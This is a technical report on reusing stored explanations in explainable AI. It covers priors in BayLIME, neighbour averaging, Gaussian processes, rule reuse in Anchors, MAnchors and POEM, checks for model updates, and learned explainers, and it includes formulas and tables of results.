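In some of the house-price curves, consistency first fell as the sample size grew and then rose. As the earlier worked example showed, runs agree least when the prior and the samples have equal weight. In the one-feature formula, the variance of the blend between runs is

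$$\frac{\alpha c n}{(\lambda+\alpha c n)^2}$$

This peaks at $1/(4\lambda)$, when $\alpha c n = \lambda$.

Kendall's W depends on the order of the features, so the dip also depends on whether the prior has them in the right order. In the following calculation, which is this report's own, feature B's true coefficient is 0.1 larger than feature A's, but A's prior mean is 0.2 larger than B's. The other values are from the earlier example ($\lambda = 20$, $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.5$), and the sampling errors are normal and independent.

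| Samples | Runs with B first, no prior | Runs with B first, prior | Pairs of runs that agree, no prior | Pairs of runs that agree, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 13% | 51% | 77% |
| 80 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 93% | 89% | 86% |

With 10 samples, the prior makes the runs agree far more often, but they get the order wrong 87% of the time. Someone who judged the two explainers by their agreement at this sample size would therefore choose the one with the prior. With 80 samples, the samples exactly offset the prior's error, and both orders are equally likely.

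### When averaging helps and when it repeats an error

Averaging over nearby inputs can improve fidelity as well as stability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues measured both in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). They defined *sensitivity* as the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, and *infidelity* as the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the attribution and the actual change.

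An explanation that is the same for every input would have zero sensitivity and be useless, but modest smoothing reduced both sensitivity and infidelity in most tests. On handwritten digits, averaging a gradient explanation over noisy copies of the image cut its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, the infidelity of a related version fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

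The proof shows that we can expect averaging to help only if the model changes more slowly than its explanations do. A gain is more likely if the errors at nearby points have different signs, so that they cancel. Noisy copies of one picture are also much closer together than 20 different houses.

Some of LIME's errors have the same sign every time, so averaging doesn't remove them. The prior mean doesn't depend on the kernel used for the new explanation, but it does depend on the kernel used for the earlier ones. If that kernel was so wide that it hid a local effect, the effect is missing from every neighbour's explanation and from their average. Changing the kernel width for the new input doesn't correct the prior's error.

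LIME's penalty on large coefficients causes a similar problem. With a penalty of 1 and samples whose weights add up to 5, LIME shrinks a true coefficient of 0.6 to 0.5 on average. Averaging 50 such explanations removes most of the noise but still gives 0.5, which BayLIME would then use as its prior mean with a precision of 50.

If earlier LIME explanations of neighbouring inputs agree with the new samples, that is only weak evidence that either is right, because both share LIME's errors. The earlier explanations add only new random samples and information about what the inputs truly have in common. Agreement with Grad-CAM is stronger evidence because Grad-CAM makes different mistakes from LIME.

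### Why counting neighbours overstates confidence

BayLIME takes the variance of the prior mean to be $1/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of neighbours $k$ therefore assumes that the squared error of the average keeps shrinking as $1/k$. This assumption is wrong if similar inputs have different true attributions.

The calculation here is also this report's own. Suppose that a feature's true attribution varies among similar inputs, including the new one, with variance $v$, and that LIME estimates each neighbour's attribution with sampling variance $e$. The average of $k$ independent neighbours then misses the new input's attribution with variance

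$$v + \frac{v+e}{k}$$

Adding neighbours shrinks only the second term. The first is the new input's own departure from the group average, and the neighbours contain no information about it. So the variance never falls below $v$, and $\lambda$ should never exceed $1/v$.

If $v = 0.04$ and $e = 0.02$, with 100 new samples as in the earlier example, using those samples alone gives a mean squared error of 0.020.

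| Neighbours | $\lambda$ by counting | $\lambda$ from the formula | Squared error, counting | Squared error, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 50 | 24 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 200 | 25 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

With 200 neighbours, counting them gives a typical error of 0.07, but the actual figure is 0.20. The prior then gets too much weight, which makes the explanation worse than if the explainer had ignored all the neighbours. With fewer than about 24 neighbours, counting gives the prior too little weight.

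That turning point depends on the units, which is another problem with counting. If a model predicts house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its coefficients are a thousand times larger, but the number of neighbours stays the same. A $\lambda$ of 20 would then imply a typical error of 22 cents.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they borrow results from earlier trials. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* (Weber, Hemmings and Koch, 2018) gives the variance of a prior based on one earlier trial as $2\tau^2 + \sigma_H^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between trials and $\sigma_H^2$ is the earlier trial's sampling variance. This matches the formula above for $k = 1$.

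In their first example, two trials of omeprazole for indigestion followed almost the same protocol in different regions but had quite different results. In one, 42.5% of treated patients had complete relief, compared with 26.0% on placebo. In the other, the figures were 33.7% and 30.5%.

A user can estimate $v$ from the stored explanations. In the example, the neighbours' coefficients would have a variance of about 0.06. Repeated runs on one input would show that 0.02 of that is sampling noise, which leaves 0.04 for $v$. Estimating $v$ separately for each feature would give each its own $\lambda$, so the prior could be strong for a feature that has the same effect everywhere and weak for one whose effect varies.

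### What counts as similar

Zhao and colleagues admit that their method is "still not rigorous enough" because they have no rule for deciding which inputs are similar. The obvious rule is to use the distance between inputs, but that distance depends on how the explainer scales the columns. If income is measured in dollars and age in years, a small difference in income outweighs any difference in age.

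In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define the neighbourhood for testing an explanation as the inputs that lie within a chosen radius and also receive the same output from the model. This keeps an approved applicant's explanation out of the average for a rejected applicant.

Both conditions can still fail near a *decision boundary*, the surface where the predicted class changes. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. Cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other because the boundary near them is jagged.

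Averaging attributions can give a wrong explanation even when the inputs are close together and have the same output. Suppose a model returns the larger of two scores, so the inputs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9) both get 0.9. The local attribution is (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), is wrong for both.

A neighbour's explanation is useful if the model behaves the same way around both inputs. The explainer can partly check this using outputs it already has. If the neighbour's linear surrogate also holds at the new input, it should predict the model's output there. In the example, the surrogate from (0.8, 0.9) ignores the first score and predicts 0.8 for (0.9, 0.8), but the model returns 0.9, so the explainer should drop that neighbour. With many features, errors can cancel and let a bad neighbour pass, so the check can only reject candidates.

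A stricter definition of similarity lowers $v$ but leaves fewer neighbours. Under the formula, a stricter definition is the better choice once there are about a dozen neighbours. Going from 50 neighbours to 10 raises the variance only from 0.041 to 0.046, whereas halving $v$ with 10 neighbours cuts it to 0.024.

### Neighbours' attributions with no new samples

Bhatt and colleagues also use neighbours to produce the explanation itself. Their method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), finds the $k$ nearest inputs and averages their Shapley values, giving closer neighbours more weight:

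$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\sum_z \phi_i(z)/D(x,z)}{\sum_z 1/D(x,z)}$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance from the new input $x$ to neighbour $z$. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a value of 0.6 and another at distance 2 has 0.3, AVA returns 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a doctor who draws on past patients. In BayLIME's terms, the prior has a weight of 1.

AVA's values are provably Shapley values, because a weighted sum of Shapley values is also a set of Shapley values. But they divide up the weighted average of the neighbours' payoffs instead of the new input's payoff. If two neighbours' values add up to 0.4 and 0.1, and their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, AVA's values add up to 0.3, even if the new prediction is 0.45 above the baseline.

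Bhatt and colleagues tested AVA on three datasets. The table shows the average distance between the explanations of nearby inputs.

| Dataset | SHAP | AVA |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Iris flowers | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC (intensive-care patients) | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Nearby inputs share many of their neighbours, so their averages will be similar. Bhatt and colleagues measured the faithfulness of six other explainers by checking whether attributions matched the change in output when they replaced features, but they report no such result for AVA.

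Some methods reuse the similar inputs rather than their explanations. DLIME picks a cluster of real data points around the input and fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on them. *ITL-LIME* (2025) combines nearby real inputs with real inputs from a related dataset. Both methods selected the same features in every repeated run; they don't draw random samples, so little can vary between runs. BayLIME scored 0.97 out of 1 for this consistency in one setting.

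### Gaussian processes over explanations

A *Gaussian process* can take account of the number of neighbours, their distances and their noise in one calculation. It is a prior over functions, here the function that assigns each input its attribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the attributions of two inputs should be correlated. Given a set of stored explanations, the variance of the predicted attribution at a new input $x^*$ is

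$$V = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^T\,(K + eI)^{-1}\,k_*$$

where $k_*$ lists the similarities between the new input and the stored ones, $K$ holds the similarities among the stored ones, and $e$ is the sampling variance of each stored explanation.

Suppose the attribution has a variance of 1 before the explainer uses any neighbours, $e$ is 0.02, and the new input has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored one. That single neighbour reduces the variance to 0.21. Another 199 neighbours at the same point reduce it only to 0.19, because the variance can't fall below $1 - 0.9^2$. This limit is a floor like $v$, and the process applies it automatically.

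The quality of the answer depends on the kernel. A kernel based on ordinary distance would treat the two patients near the jagged boundary as almost interchangeable. Hill and colleagues therefore built GPEC, which samples points on the decision boundary, measures the distances between them along the boundary, and gives more weight to points near the two inputs being compared. A winding boundary makes these distances longer and the similarity lower. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the similarity.

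GPEC was tested on models simplified through *regularisation*, a penalty on complexity, which should smooth the decision boundary. On German credit data, its average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 as the penalty increased. With an ordinary distance kernel, average uncertainty rose from 0.33 to 2.53, although the model had become simpler.

After training, GPEC took 0.11 seconds to estimate the uncertainty of 100 census explanations, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. That time excludes finding the boundary, which requires many queries when the model is a black box. GPEC works only for classifiers and may miss changes in the model's behavior far from any boundary. Hill and colleagues use it to warn about unreliable explanations, not to improve them, but BayLIME could take a prior mean and a separate $\lambda$ for each feature from the same kind of process.

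Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, predict new explanations from old ones. They place a Gaussian process on the model's output and derive the prior this implies for the model's Shapley values, which they call the *Shapley prior*. This prior links different features as well as different inputs, so a stored Shapley value for one feature can inform the prediction for another.

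A test on 442 diabetes patients with 10 features each used 70% of the explanations to predict the rest. Over 10 repetitions, the Shapley prior had lower error than a random forest or a neural network trained for the same task, whether the model being explained was a Gaussian process, a random forest or a neural network. Explanations of the Gaussian process were the easiest to predict, probably because its output changes more smoothly.

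The exact method's computation grows quickly because it sums over every subset of features (1,024 for these patients) and its table of similarities has a row for every feature of every stored explanation (about 3,090 here). The test compared only the size of the errors, so before using the predicted variances to set $\lambda$, a user would need to hold back some stored explanations and check that about 95% of them fall within their 95% intervals.

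## Stored rules and decision trees reused for new inputs

An explainer can't average stored rules the way it can average the attributions of similar inputs, because conditions such as "best" and "not bad" have no midpoint. It has to reuse a stored rule whole or adapt it to the new input. Either approach can save a lot of work, since finding a rule from scratch often takes thousands of queries to the model.

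### How Anchors finds a rule

The *precision* of a rule $A$ is the share of perturbed samples satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original input $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr)$$

A rule's *coverage* is the share of all perturbed samples that satisfy it. Adding a condition never increases coverage and usually raises precision. Anchors searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough.

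The search starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. For example, a model might label the film review "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" positive. The figures in this example are invented and assume that each word remains in half of the samples.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| "seen" | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| "best" | 0.85 | 0.50 |
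| "best" and "ever" | 0.96 | 0.25 |

To estimate these precisions, Anchors spends its samples where the choice is close. It keeps sampling two candidates, the one with the highest estimate and the rival that could still turn out better, until the rival can't be ahead by more than a small margin. It then samples the winner until it is confident that the precision is above or below the target $\tau$. The condition for returning a rule is

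$$P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. They kept the ten best candidates after each round so that one poor early choice couldn't spoil the result. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Some rules apply to so few inputs that they are hardly worth storing. The model gave one man in the census data a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, so almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. The rule for his prediction had to include nine of his twelve features, so it would fit very few other people.

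### Reusing rules and samples for tables

When Anchors tests a rule for a row of a table, it fills in the columns that the rule doesn't fix, drawing from the same dataset for every row. The rule therefore has the same precision for every row that satisfies it and gets the same prediction, so an explainer can reuse it unchanged for those rows. On data about released prisoners, a randomly chosen anchor covered only 4.8% of the test rows on average, but ten anchors chosen to cover as many rows as possible covered about half. Ribeiro and colleagues intended such a set to summarize the model for human readers. The result also suggests that an explainer could answer many requests from a tiny store of rules, with one lookup and one query to the model for each.

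Samples can also be reused for new inputs. *Shahin* (Hasani, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues, 2021) reports that querying a random forest took up 88% of LIME's running time and 92% of Anchors'. The forest's output for a generated sample is the same whichever input is being explained. Shahin therefore finds combinations of values that often occur together in a batch of inputs, generates 100 samples containing each combination, and queries the model on them once. For later explanations, it retrieves the matching stored samples and queries the model only for the rest.

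The table shows the average number of seconds per explanation for 1,000 rows of census data.

| Explainer | Without sharing | Shahin, all rows known in advance | Shahin, rows arriving one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.67 | 1.84 | 5.59 |
| Anchors | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

For a batch of 50,000 rows, Shahin made LIME about 21 times faster, and one machine with Shahin was 2.6 times as fast as eight machines without it. Choosing what to store mattered, because a simpler scheme that kept every sample until memory ran out did well on small batches but worse on large ones.

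Hasani and colleagues describe the reuse as exact. Anchors and Kernel SHAP gave identical explanations with and without it, and LIME's coefficients changed by at most 0.1, about as much as they change between two random seeds. The claim holds as long as the explainer uses a stored sample only where it would have kept that combination of values anyway.

Sharing stored samples can put the same error in many explanations, and comparing single explanations would not reveal it. If the 100 samples for married graduates happen to make education look too important, every married graduate's explanation will overstate education's importance, and averaging the explanations won't remove the error.

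### MAnchors: storing half-finished rules

For text and images, the samples are altered copies of one particular input, so its samples and measured precisions don't carry over to another. The conditions may not carry over either, since a rule that requires the word "best" is useless for a sentence without it. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, get around this by storing general rules from partway through the search and adapting them. The procedure has four steps:

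1. MAnchors finds the stored input most similar to the new one. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.6 in the experiments), it runs the ordinary Anchors search and stores an intermediate rule with a precision of at least 0.8.
2. If the similarity is high enough, it takes the stored rule and swaps each condition for the nearest feature in the new input. For text, nearness is the distance between two words in the embedding space of BERT, a language model. For images, it is the distance between embedded superpixels.
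3. It draws a few samples and removes swapped conditions that contribute little.
4. It resumes the Anchors search from there and adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

In the invented figures above, the rule "best" has a precision of 0.85, which is high enough to store the rule but too low to return it. The model then labels another sentence positive, "He was really nice today and helped me a lot." The word in it nearest to "best" is "nice", so the search resumes from "nice". This leaves Anchors nine pairs of words to compare, whereas starting from scratch it would have to compare ten one-word rules and then up to 45 pairs.

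This shortcut can miss a rule that covers more samples, because MAnchors does not check the other 36 pairs or the other single words. If "helped" alone had a precision of 0.95, the full search would return it, but MAnchors might return "nice" and "helped" instead, which covers half as many samples.

Starting from a badly matched rule leads MAnchors to a longer rule rather than an imprecise one, because it measures precision with new queries against the model's prediction for the new input. The same was true of the logic solvers that started from a poor attribution, although they proved their answers, while MAnchors relies on sampling.

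This safeguard matters for tabular data, where Yu and colleagues define nearness as the absolute difference between two numbers. Their algorithm, as written, doesn't restrict matches to the same column, so a condition on an age of 40 could become a condition on a 40-hour working week. Sampling should remove most such conditions, but swapping only within the same column would make more sense.

### How much time MAnchors saves

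| Model and task | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513 | 59 | 8.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B, film reviews | 270 | 59 | 4.6 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B, news topics | 259 | 89 | 2.9 | 66% |
| Random forest, income | 8.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 54% |
| YOLOv8, photographs | 61 | 32 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 51% |
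| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 46% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 | 19 | 1.7 | 32% |

The language models gained most, and saving time also matters most for them. At these averages, explaining all 2,100 film reviews for Llama one after another would take about 300 hours with Anchors and 34 with MAnchors. The store was useful after about 100 inputs per category and used only about 3 megabytes of extra memory. MAnchors also needs no training beforehand, unlike the learned explainers in the next section.

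For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew by 24%, from 4.34 conditions to 5.39. Yu and colleagues chose the fastest settings that kept the average change in coverage below 10% and in length below 25%, so the rules are about as long as they allowed. On film reviews with Gemma, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13, a bigger loss than they accepted when choosing the settings. On news topics it fell only from 0.50 to 0.48.

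A stricter similarity threshold generally improves coverage, because the retrieved rules fit the new input better. It also makes MAnchors slower, because fewer inputs have a match and the store takes longer to fill. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 gave a reasonable balance. Storing rules later in the search, when their precision is higher, saves more time but slightly reduces coverage.

The rules in these experiments carry a weaker guarantee than those in the 2018 Anchors paper. Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6 and describe this as the Anchors default, but the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition above, a rule at 0.6 needs only a 40% probability of reaching a precision of 0.95. Both methods ran with the same value, so the speed comparison is fair. With $\delta$ at 0.05, both would probably take more queries, and the speed-up might differ.

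### POEM: storing whole decision trees

In *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025) store finished surrogates for image classifiers. Their system, POEM, builds on a slower explainer called ABELE. ABELE uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (four or eight here) and can turn them back into an image. ABELE varies these numbers, turns the variants into images, has the black box classify them and fits a decision tree to the results. The rule is the branch of the tree that the original image follows.

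Readers can't interpret a condition like "the third number is below 0.5", so ABELE shows generated images that satisfy the rule and keep the same class, others that get a different class, and a heat map.

POEM runs ABELE on 5,000 images in advance. For each one it stores the compressed image, the neighbourhood of variants and the tree. When a new image arrives, POEM goes through the stored images from the nearest outwards and uses the first tree for which all of these hold:

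- The black box gives both images the same class.
- The new image lies inside the stored neighbourhood.
- The new image follows the same branch of the tree as the stored image.

If no tree qualifies, POEM runs ABELE on the new image and adds the result to the store. The table gives the results for neural networks.

| Dataset | Images with a match | ABELE, seconds | POEM, reported seconds | POEM, seconds with misses added |
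|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 95.8% | 230 | 15 | 24 |
| Clothing (10 classes) | 99.4% | 282 | 13 | 14 |
| Handwritten letters (26 classes) | 72.2% | 299 | 51 | 120 |

The reported averages almost certainly exclude the images without a match. On letters, ABELE had to process 27.8% of the images, and at 299 seconds each, these alone would add 83 seconds to the average. The last column is an estimate that includes these images at ABELE's average time. With them included, the saving on letters falls from 83% to 60%, while the saving on the clothing pictures barely changes.

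Letters do worse because the same 5,000 trees have to cover 26 classes. A bigger store improves the match rate, which rose from 86.6% to 98.0% for a random forest on digits when the store grew from 500 trees to 5,000. But building a store of 5,000 takes about 13 days of computing at ABELE's speed for digits. A method such as *ExplainReduce* (2025), which selects a small set of local surrogates that together approximate the model, could help decide which trees to keep. Russo and colleagues want fast explanations for uses like driving, where even 13 seconds is a long wait.

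There is less evidence on quality. POEM's heat maps for digits scored 19.5 on a deletion test, and the probability fell steeply as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Russo and colleagues report no such score for ABELE, so the test can't show whether reuse made the maps worse. They compared the example images by looking at a selection. POEM also generates those images in a new way, so they would differ from ABELE's even without a store.

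The POEM paper calls the explanations stable by design because the same image always retrieves the same tree. This is true as long as the set of stored trees doesn't change. Once POEM adds a tree for a more similar image, the original image may get a different explanation.

### Testing a rule or trusting a match

MAnchors tests an adapted rule on the model before returning it, whereas POEM's three conditions establish only that the new image fits a tree ABELE built around another image. The previous section showed how nearby inputs can get the same class for different reasons. The new image can meet all three conditions even if the tree imitates the black box badly near that image.

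POEM could detect this from the queries it already makes. To produce its example images, it generates variants that satisfy the rule, queries the black box for their classes and discards any with the wrong class. Among the variants realistic enough to use, the share with the right class estimates the rule's precision. If 40 of 100 have the wrong class, the precision is about 0.6, and POEM could reject the tree and try the next one.

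### When the model changes

Stored results reflect the model as it was when the explainer saved them. If the model is later updated and nobody notices, MAnchors wastes some queries on outdated starting points but still tests the final rule on the current model. Shahin would mix outputs from the old and new models in one regression, and POEM would explain the new model with a tree fitted to the old one.

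How much this matters depends on the update. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared attributions before and after 45 changes to classical models. Cosmetic changes, such as a different way of searching for nearest neighbours, left the ten most important features unchanged. Making boosted trees deeper on breast cancer data redistributed importance the most. *ReasonX* (2026) imitated retraining by training two small decision trees on separate halves of a census dataset, and found that some rules about what would change a prediction no longer fully held.

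A model's explanation can change even when its prediction doesn't, so checking the prediction isn't enough to justify reusing a stored explanation. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heat maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks. They included only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times, so a check on the predicted class would have passed for all of them. Yet the overlap between old and new maps ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on the network and the heat-map method. These methods use a network's gradients, so black-box explanations might shift by a different amount.

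A company that runs its own model can label each stored explanation with the model's version. Outsiders often can't, because providers change models without announcing it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 access points to language models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per access point every 14 months. Their test sends the single letter "x" and checks whether the probabilities of the first output token have changed. It costs about 14 cents a year per access point, but only 23% of the access points they could reach on one large marketplace return these probabilities.

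*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output tokens. It looks for inputs on which a tiny change to the model can alter the outputs dramatically, then keeps sending those inputs. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest black-box method. None of these tests reveals what changed, so new hardware could trigger an alarm even though the explanations still hold.

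Russo and colleagues suggest that a rise in failed matches could signal drift in the data. It would be a poor sign of a changed model, because the current model affects only one of POEM's three conditions, the check on the class. The other two depend only on the autoencoder and the stored tree.

### Checking old entries cheaply

Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, test stored explanations before reusing them. Discarding them all after every model update would be safe but wasteful. Their service reuses an explanation if the new input is similar, the prediction is the same and the recorded fidelity is high enough. If the explanation comes from an earlier version of the model, the service also draws 15 perturbed samples and compares the model's outputs with the surrogate's.

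With retraining every six hours, this spot check caught 95.5% of the invalid explanations. Without it, average fidelity fell from 0.923 to 0.887. The service answered 72% of requests from the store and cut the average delay from 68 to 42 milliseconds.

Their measure of fidelity is one minus the average gap between the surrogate's output and the model's, so a useless explanation can score well. If the model's output stays between 0.90 and 0.98 around some input, a surrogate that always predicts 0.94 scores at least 0.96, although it identifies no important features.

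Singh and Roy require a stored explanation to be faithful for the new input, but for entries from the current version, their algorithm looks up only the fidelity recorded earlier. Running the spot check on those entries too would fix this, using 15 queries per entry.

Fifteen samples are too few to check a stored rule. Suppose a tool keeps a rule if the prediction changes in at most two of 15 samples. It would keep 96% of rules whose precision is still 0.95, but also 40% of rules whose precision has dropped to 0.80. With 60 samples and at most six changes, it would keep 97% of the good rules and only 3% of the bad ones. Checking 60 samples still takes far less computation than a new search.

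An age limit on stored material needs no queries. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), a system for monitoring data centres, shows stored context until it reaches a maximum age, then recomputes it. This cut the average time for the explanation stage from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds. But an age limit doesn't detect changes, so if an update arrives just after a refresh, the stored material may be wrong until the limit runs out. It therefore works best alongside a check on the model itself.

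## Learned explainers as a first guess

Besides supplying the nearest match, a store of past explanations can be used to train a *learned explainer*, a model that predicts a new input's attribution in one step, without perturbed samples. Researchers call this approach *amortized* because the computation used for training is spread over all later explanations. The prediction may be wrong, so it makes sense to treat it as a prior mean. One system estimates from data how much weight to give that prior.

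### Training on noisy explanations

A learned explainer may need thousands of training explanations, and accurate ones take many queries each. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, showed that cheap, inaccurate ones will do if they are right on average. Training minimises the squared gap between the predicted attribution $g(x)$ and a noisy sampled one, $\tilde\phi(x)$. If $\phi(x)$ is the exact attribution, then

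$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-\tilde\phi(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2 + \text{noise variance}$$

The noise variance doesn't depend on $g$, so the explainer that best fits the noisy explanations also best fits the exact ones.

In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, sampling a single order of arrival gives feature 1 a value of either 1/4 or −1/4, while the true value is 0. Over many such estimates, an explainer's average squared error is 1/8 if it always predicts 1/4 and 1/16 if it always predicts 0. Training therefore favours 0, although no training example contained it.

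Noise slows training, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that enough of it could make the method ineffective. Bias is worse because more examples don't remove it. For example, the shrinkage from LIME's penalty would carry over to the learned explainer. When Covert and colleagues trained an explainer on estimates from SGD-Shapley, a sampling method with a known bias, the learned explanations were poor, consistent with their theory.

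Unlike a plain average of neighbours' attributions, a learned explainer can account for how the new input's attributions differ from its neighbours', as far as the input's features predict this. For example, it could learn that floor area matters more for houses in a city centre.

Covert and colleagues tested the method on photographs divided into 196 patches, using Kernel SHAP to produce the training explanations. Even when these explanations used only 512 samples each, the learned explainer's predictions were much closer to the truth than the explanations it was trained on. The learned explainer was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its training explanations used roughly a tenth as many.

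The learned explainer was also more accurate than sampling alone when both used the same amount of computation per photo, for sets of 250 to 10,000 photos. Someone who has to explain a whole dataset therefore needs no extra queries, because they can train the explainer on the sampled explanations they would have computed anyway and get more accurate versions back. LIME's attributions were harder to learn than Shapley values because their scale varies more between inputs, but the predictions were still more accurate than the explanations used for training.

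Researchers have not settled whether many rough explanations or fewer accurate ones make better training data. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trained an explainer for text classifiers using the most stable sampler it tested, which averages 25 random orders.

### Spotting an unreliable prediction

A learned explainer can be accurate on average but fail badly on some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a language model classified as negative. The learned explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly credited "Better than". The paper's method keeps a learned explanation if it looks reliable, and otherwise blends it with a freshly sampled one. The paper tests two signals of reliability.

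Disagreement among retrained copies of the explainer is one signal that a prediction may be unreliable. The explainer was trained 20 times with different random seeds, and the variance of the predictions for each feature was measured and then averaged over the features. A prediction looks reliable if three copies give a feature 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, but not if they give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The copies use the same training explanations, so retraining takes computing time but no new queries. However, they can all make the same mistake, especially if the training explanations were biased.

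The other signal is a learned error predictor, a small network trained to predict the squared gap between the learned explanation and a sampled one. That gap includes the sampling noise, which can mislead the predictor. For example, if two learned explanations have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.03, and the sampled explanations have noise variances of 0.05 and 0.01, the gaps average 0.06 and 0.04, so the better explanation looks worse. In the experiments on text, however, this signal identified the bad explanations almost as well as their true errors would have.

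The user chooses what share of inputs should keep their learned explanation, and held-out inputs are used to find the threshold that gives that share. If a sampled explanation takes $n$ queries and the user allows an average of $N$ queries per input, the share must be at least $(n+1-N)/n$. With $n = 32$ and $N = 10$, this minimum is about 72%.

### Fitting the prior weight

For the remaining inputs, the method returns

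$$w L + (1-w)\,S$$

where $L$ is the learned explanation, $S$ is the sampled one and $w$ is the prior weight. To find $w$, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use held-out inputs for which they have also computed a separate reference explanation $R$. The value that brings the blends closest to the references is

$$w = \frac{\sum (S-R)\cdot(S-L)}{\sum \lVert S-L\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over the held-out inputs, and the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results.

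Take one input with two features, where $L$ is (0.5, 0.1), $S$ is (0.3, 0.3) and $R$ is (0.42, 0.20). Then $S-R$ is (−0.12, 0.10) and $S-L$ is (−0.2, 0.2), so

$$w = \frac{0.024+0.020}{0.04+0.04} = 0.55$$

and the blend is (0.41, 0.19). Its squared distance from the reference is 0.0002, compared with 0.016 for the learned explanation and 0.024 for the sampled one. The fit is this close because the example uses the same input to choose $w$ and to judge the result. In practice the method groups held-out inputs by their reliability signal and fits one $w$ per group, so a less reliable group can get a lower weight.

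The formula can give a $w$ outside the range 0 to 1. If the reference were (0.2, 0.4), $w$ would be −0.5, and the blend would move away from the learned explanation. With few held-out inputs this could happen by chance, so a tool should keep $w$ within that range.

The reference $R$ is another sampled explanation, averaged over 12 random orders, because exact explanations take too many queries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the fitted $w$ is probably close to the ideal one if the reference is accurate enough and the group is large. A noisy reference still leaves the numerator right on average if its noise is unrelated to the errors in $S$ and $L$. The reference has to come from a separate draw of samples. If a tool reused the same draw for $S$ and $R$, their difference would be zero, so $w$ would be zero and the learned explanation would be ignored. A bias that $S$ and $R$ share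 would also distort $w$, and the tool couldn't detect it from the held-out inputs.

### Results on four datasets

Monteiro Paes and colleagues took 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets and used half for training, a quarter for fitting $w$ and the threshold, and a quarter for testing. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult, 12 features), whether an article will be widely shared (News, 58 features), whether a review is positive or negative (Yelp), and whether a text is toxic (Toxigen). The errors below are mean squared distances from Kernel SHAP explanations that used far more queries, including over 8,000 for each text.

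| Dataset | All inputs | Half judged most reliable | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the unreliable half of the learned explanations had about eight times the error of the reliable half, so the signals were very useful. On News the ratio was only 1.6, and a user who kept only the reliable half would keep many mediocre explanations.

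Blending the learned and sampled explanations was more accurate than using either alone on all four datasets. The sampled explanations were more accurate than the learned ones on Adult and Yelp, but less accurate on News and Toxigen. Their lower accuracy on News is unsurprising, because they used 32 queries there for 58 features.

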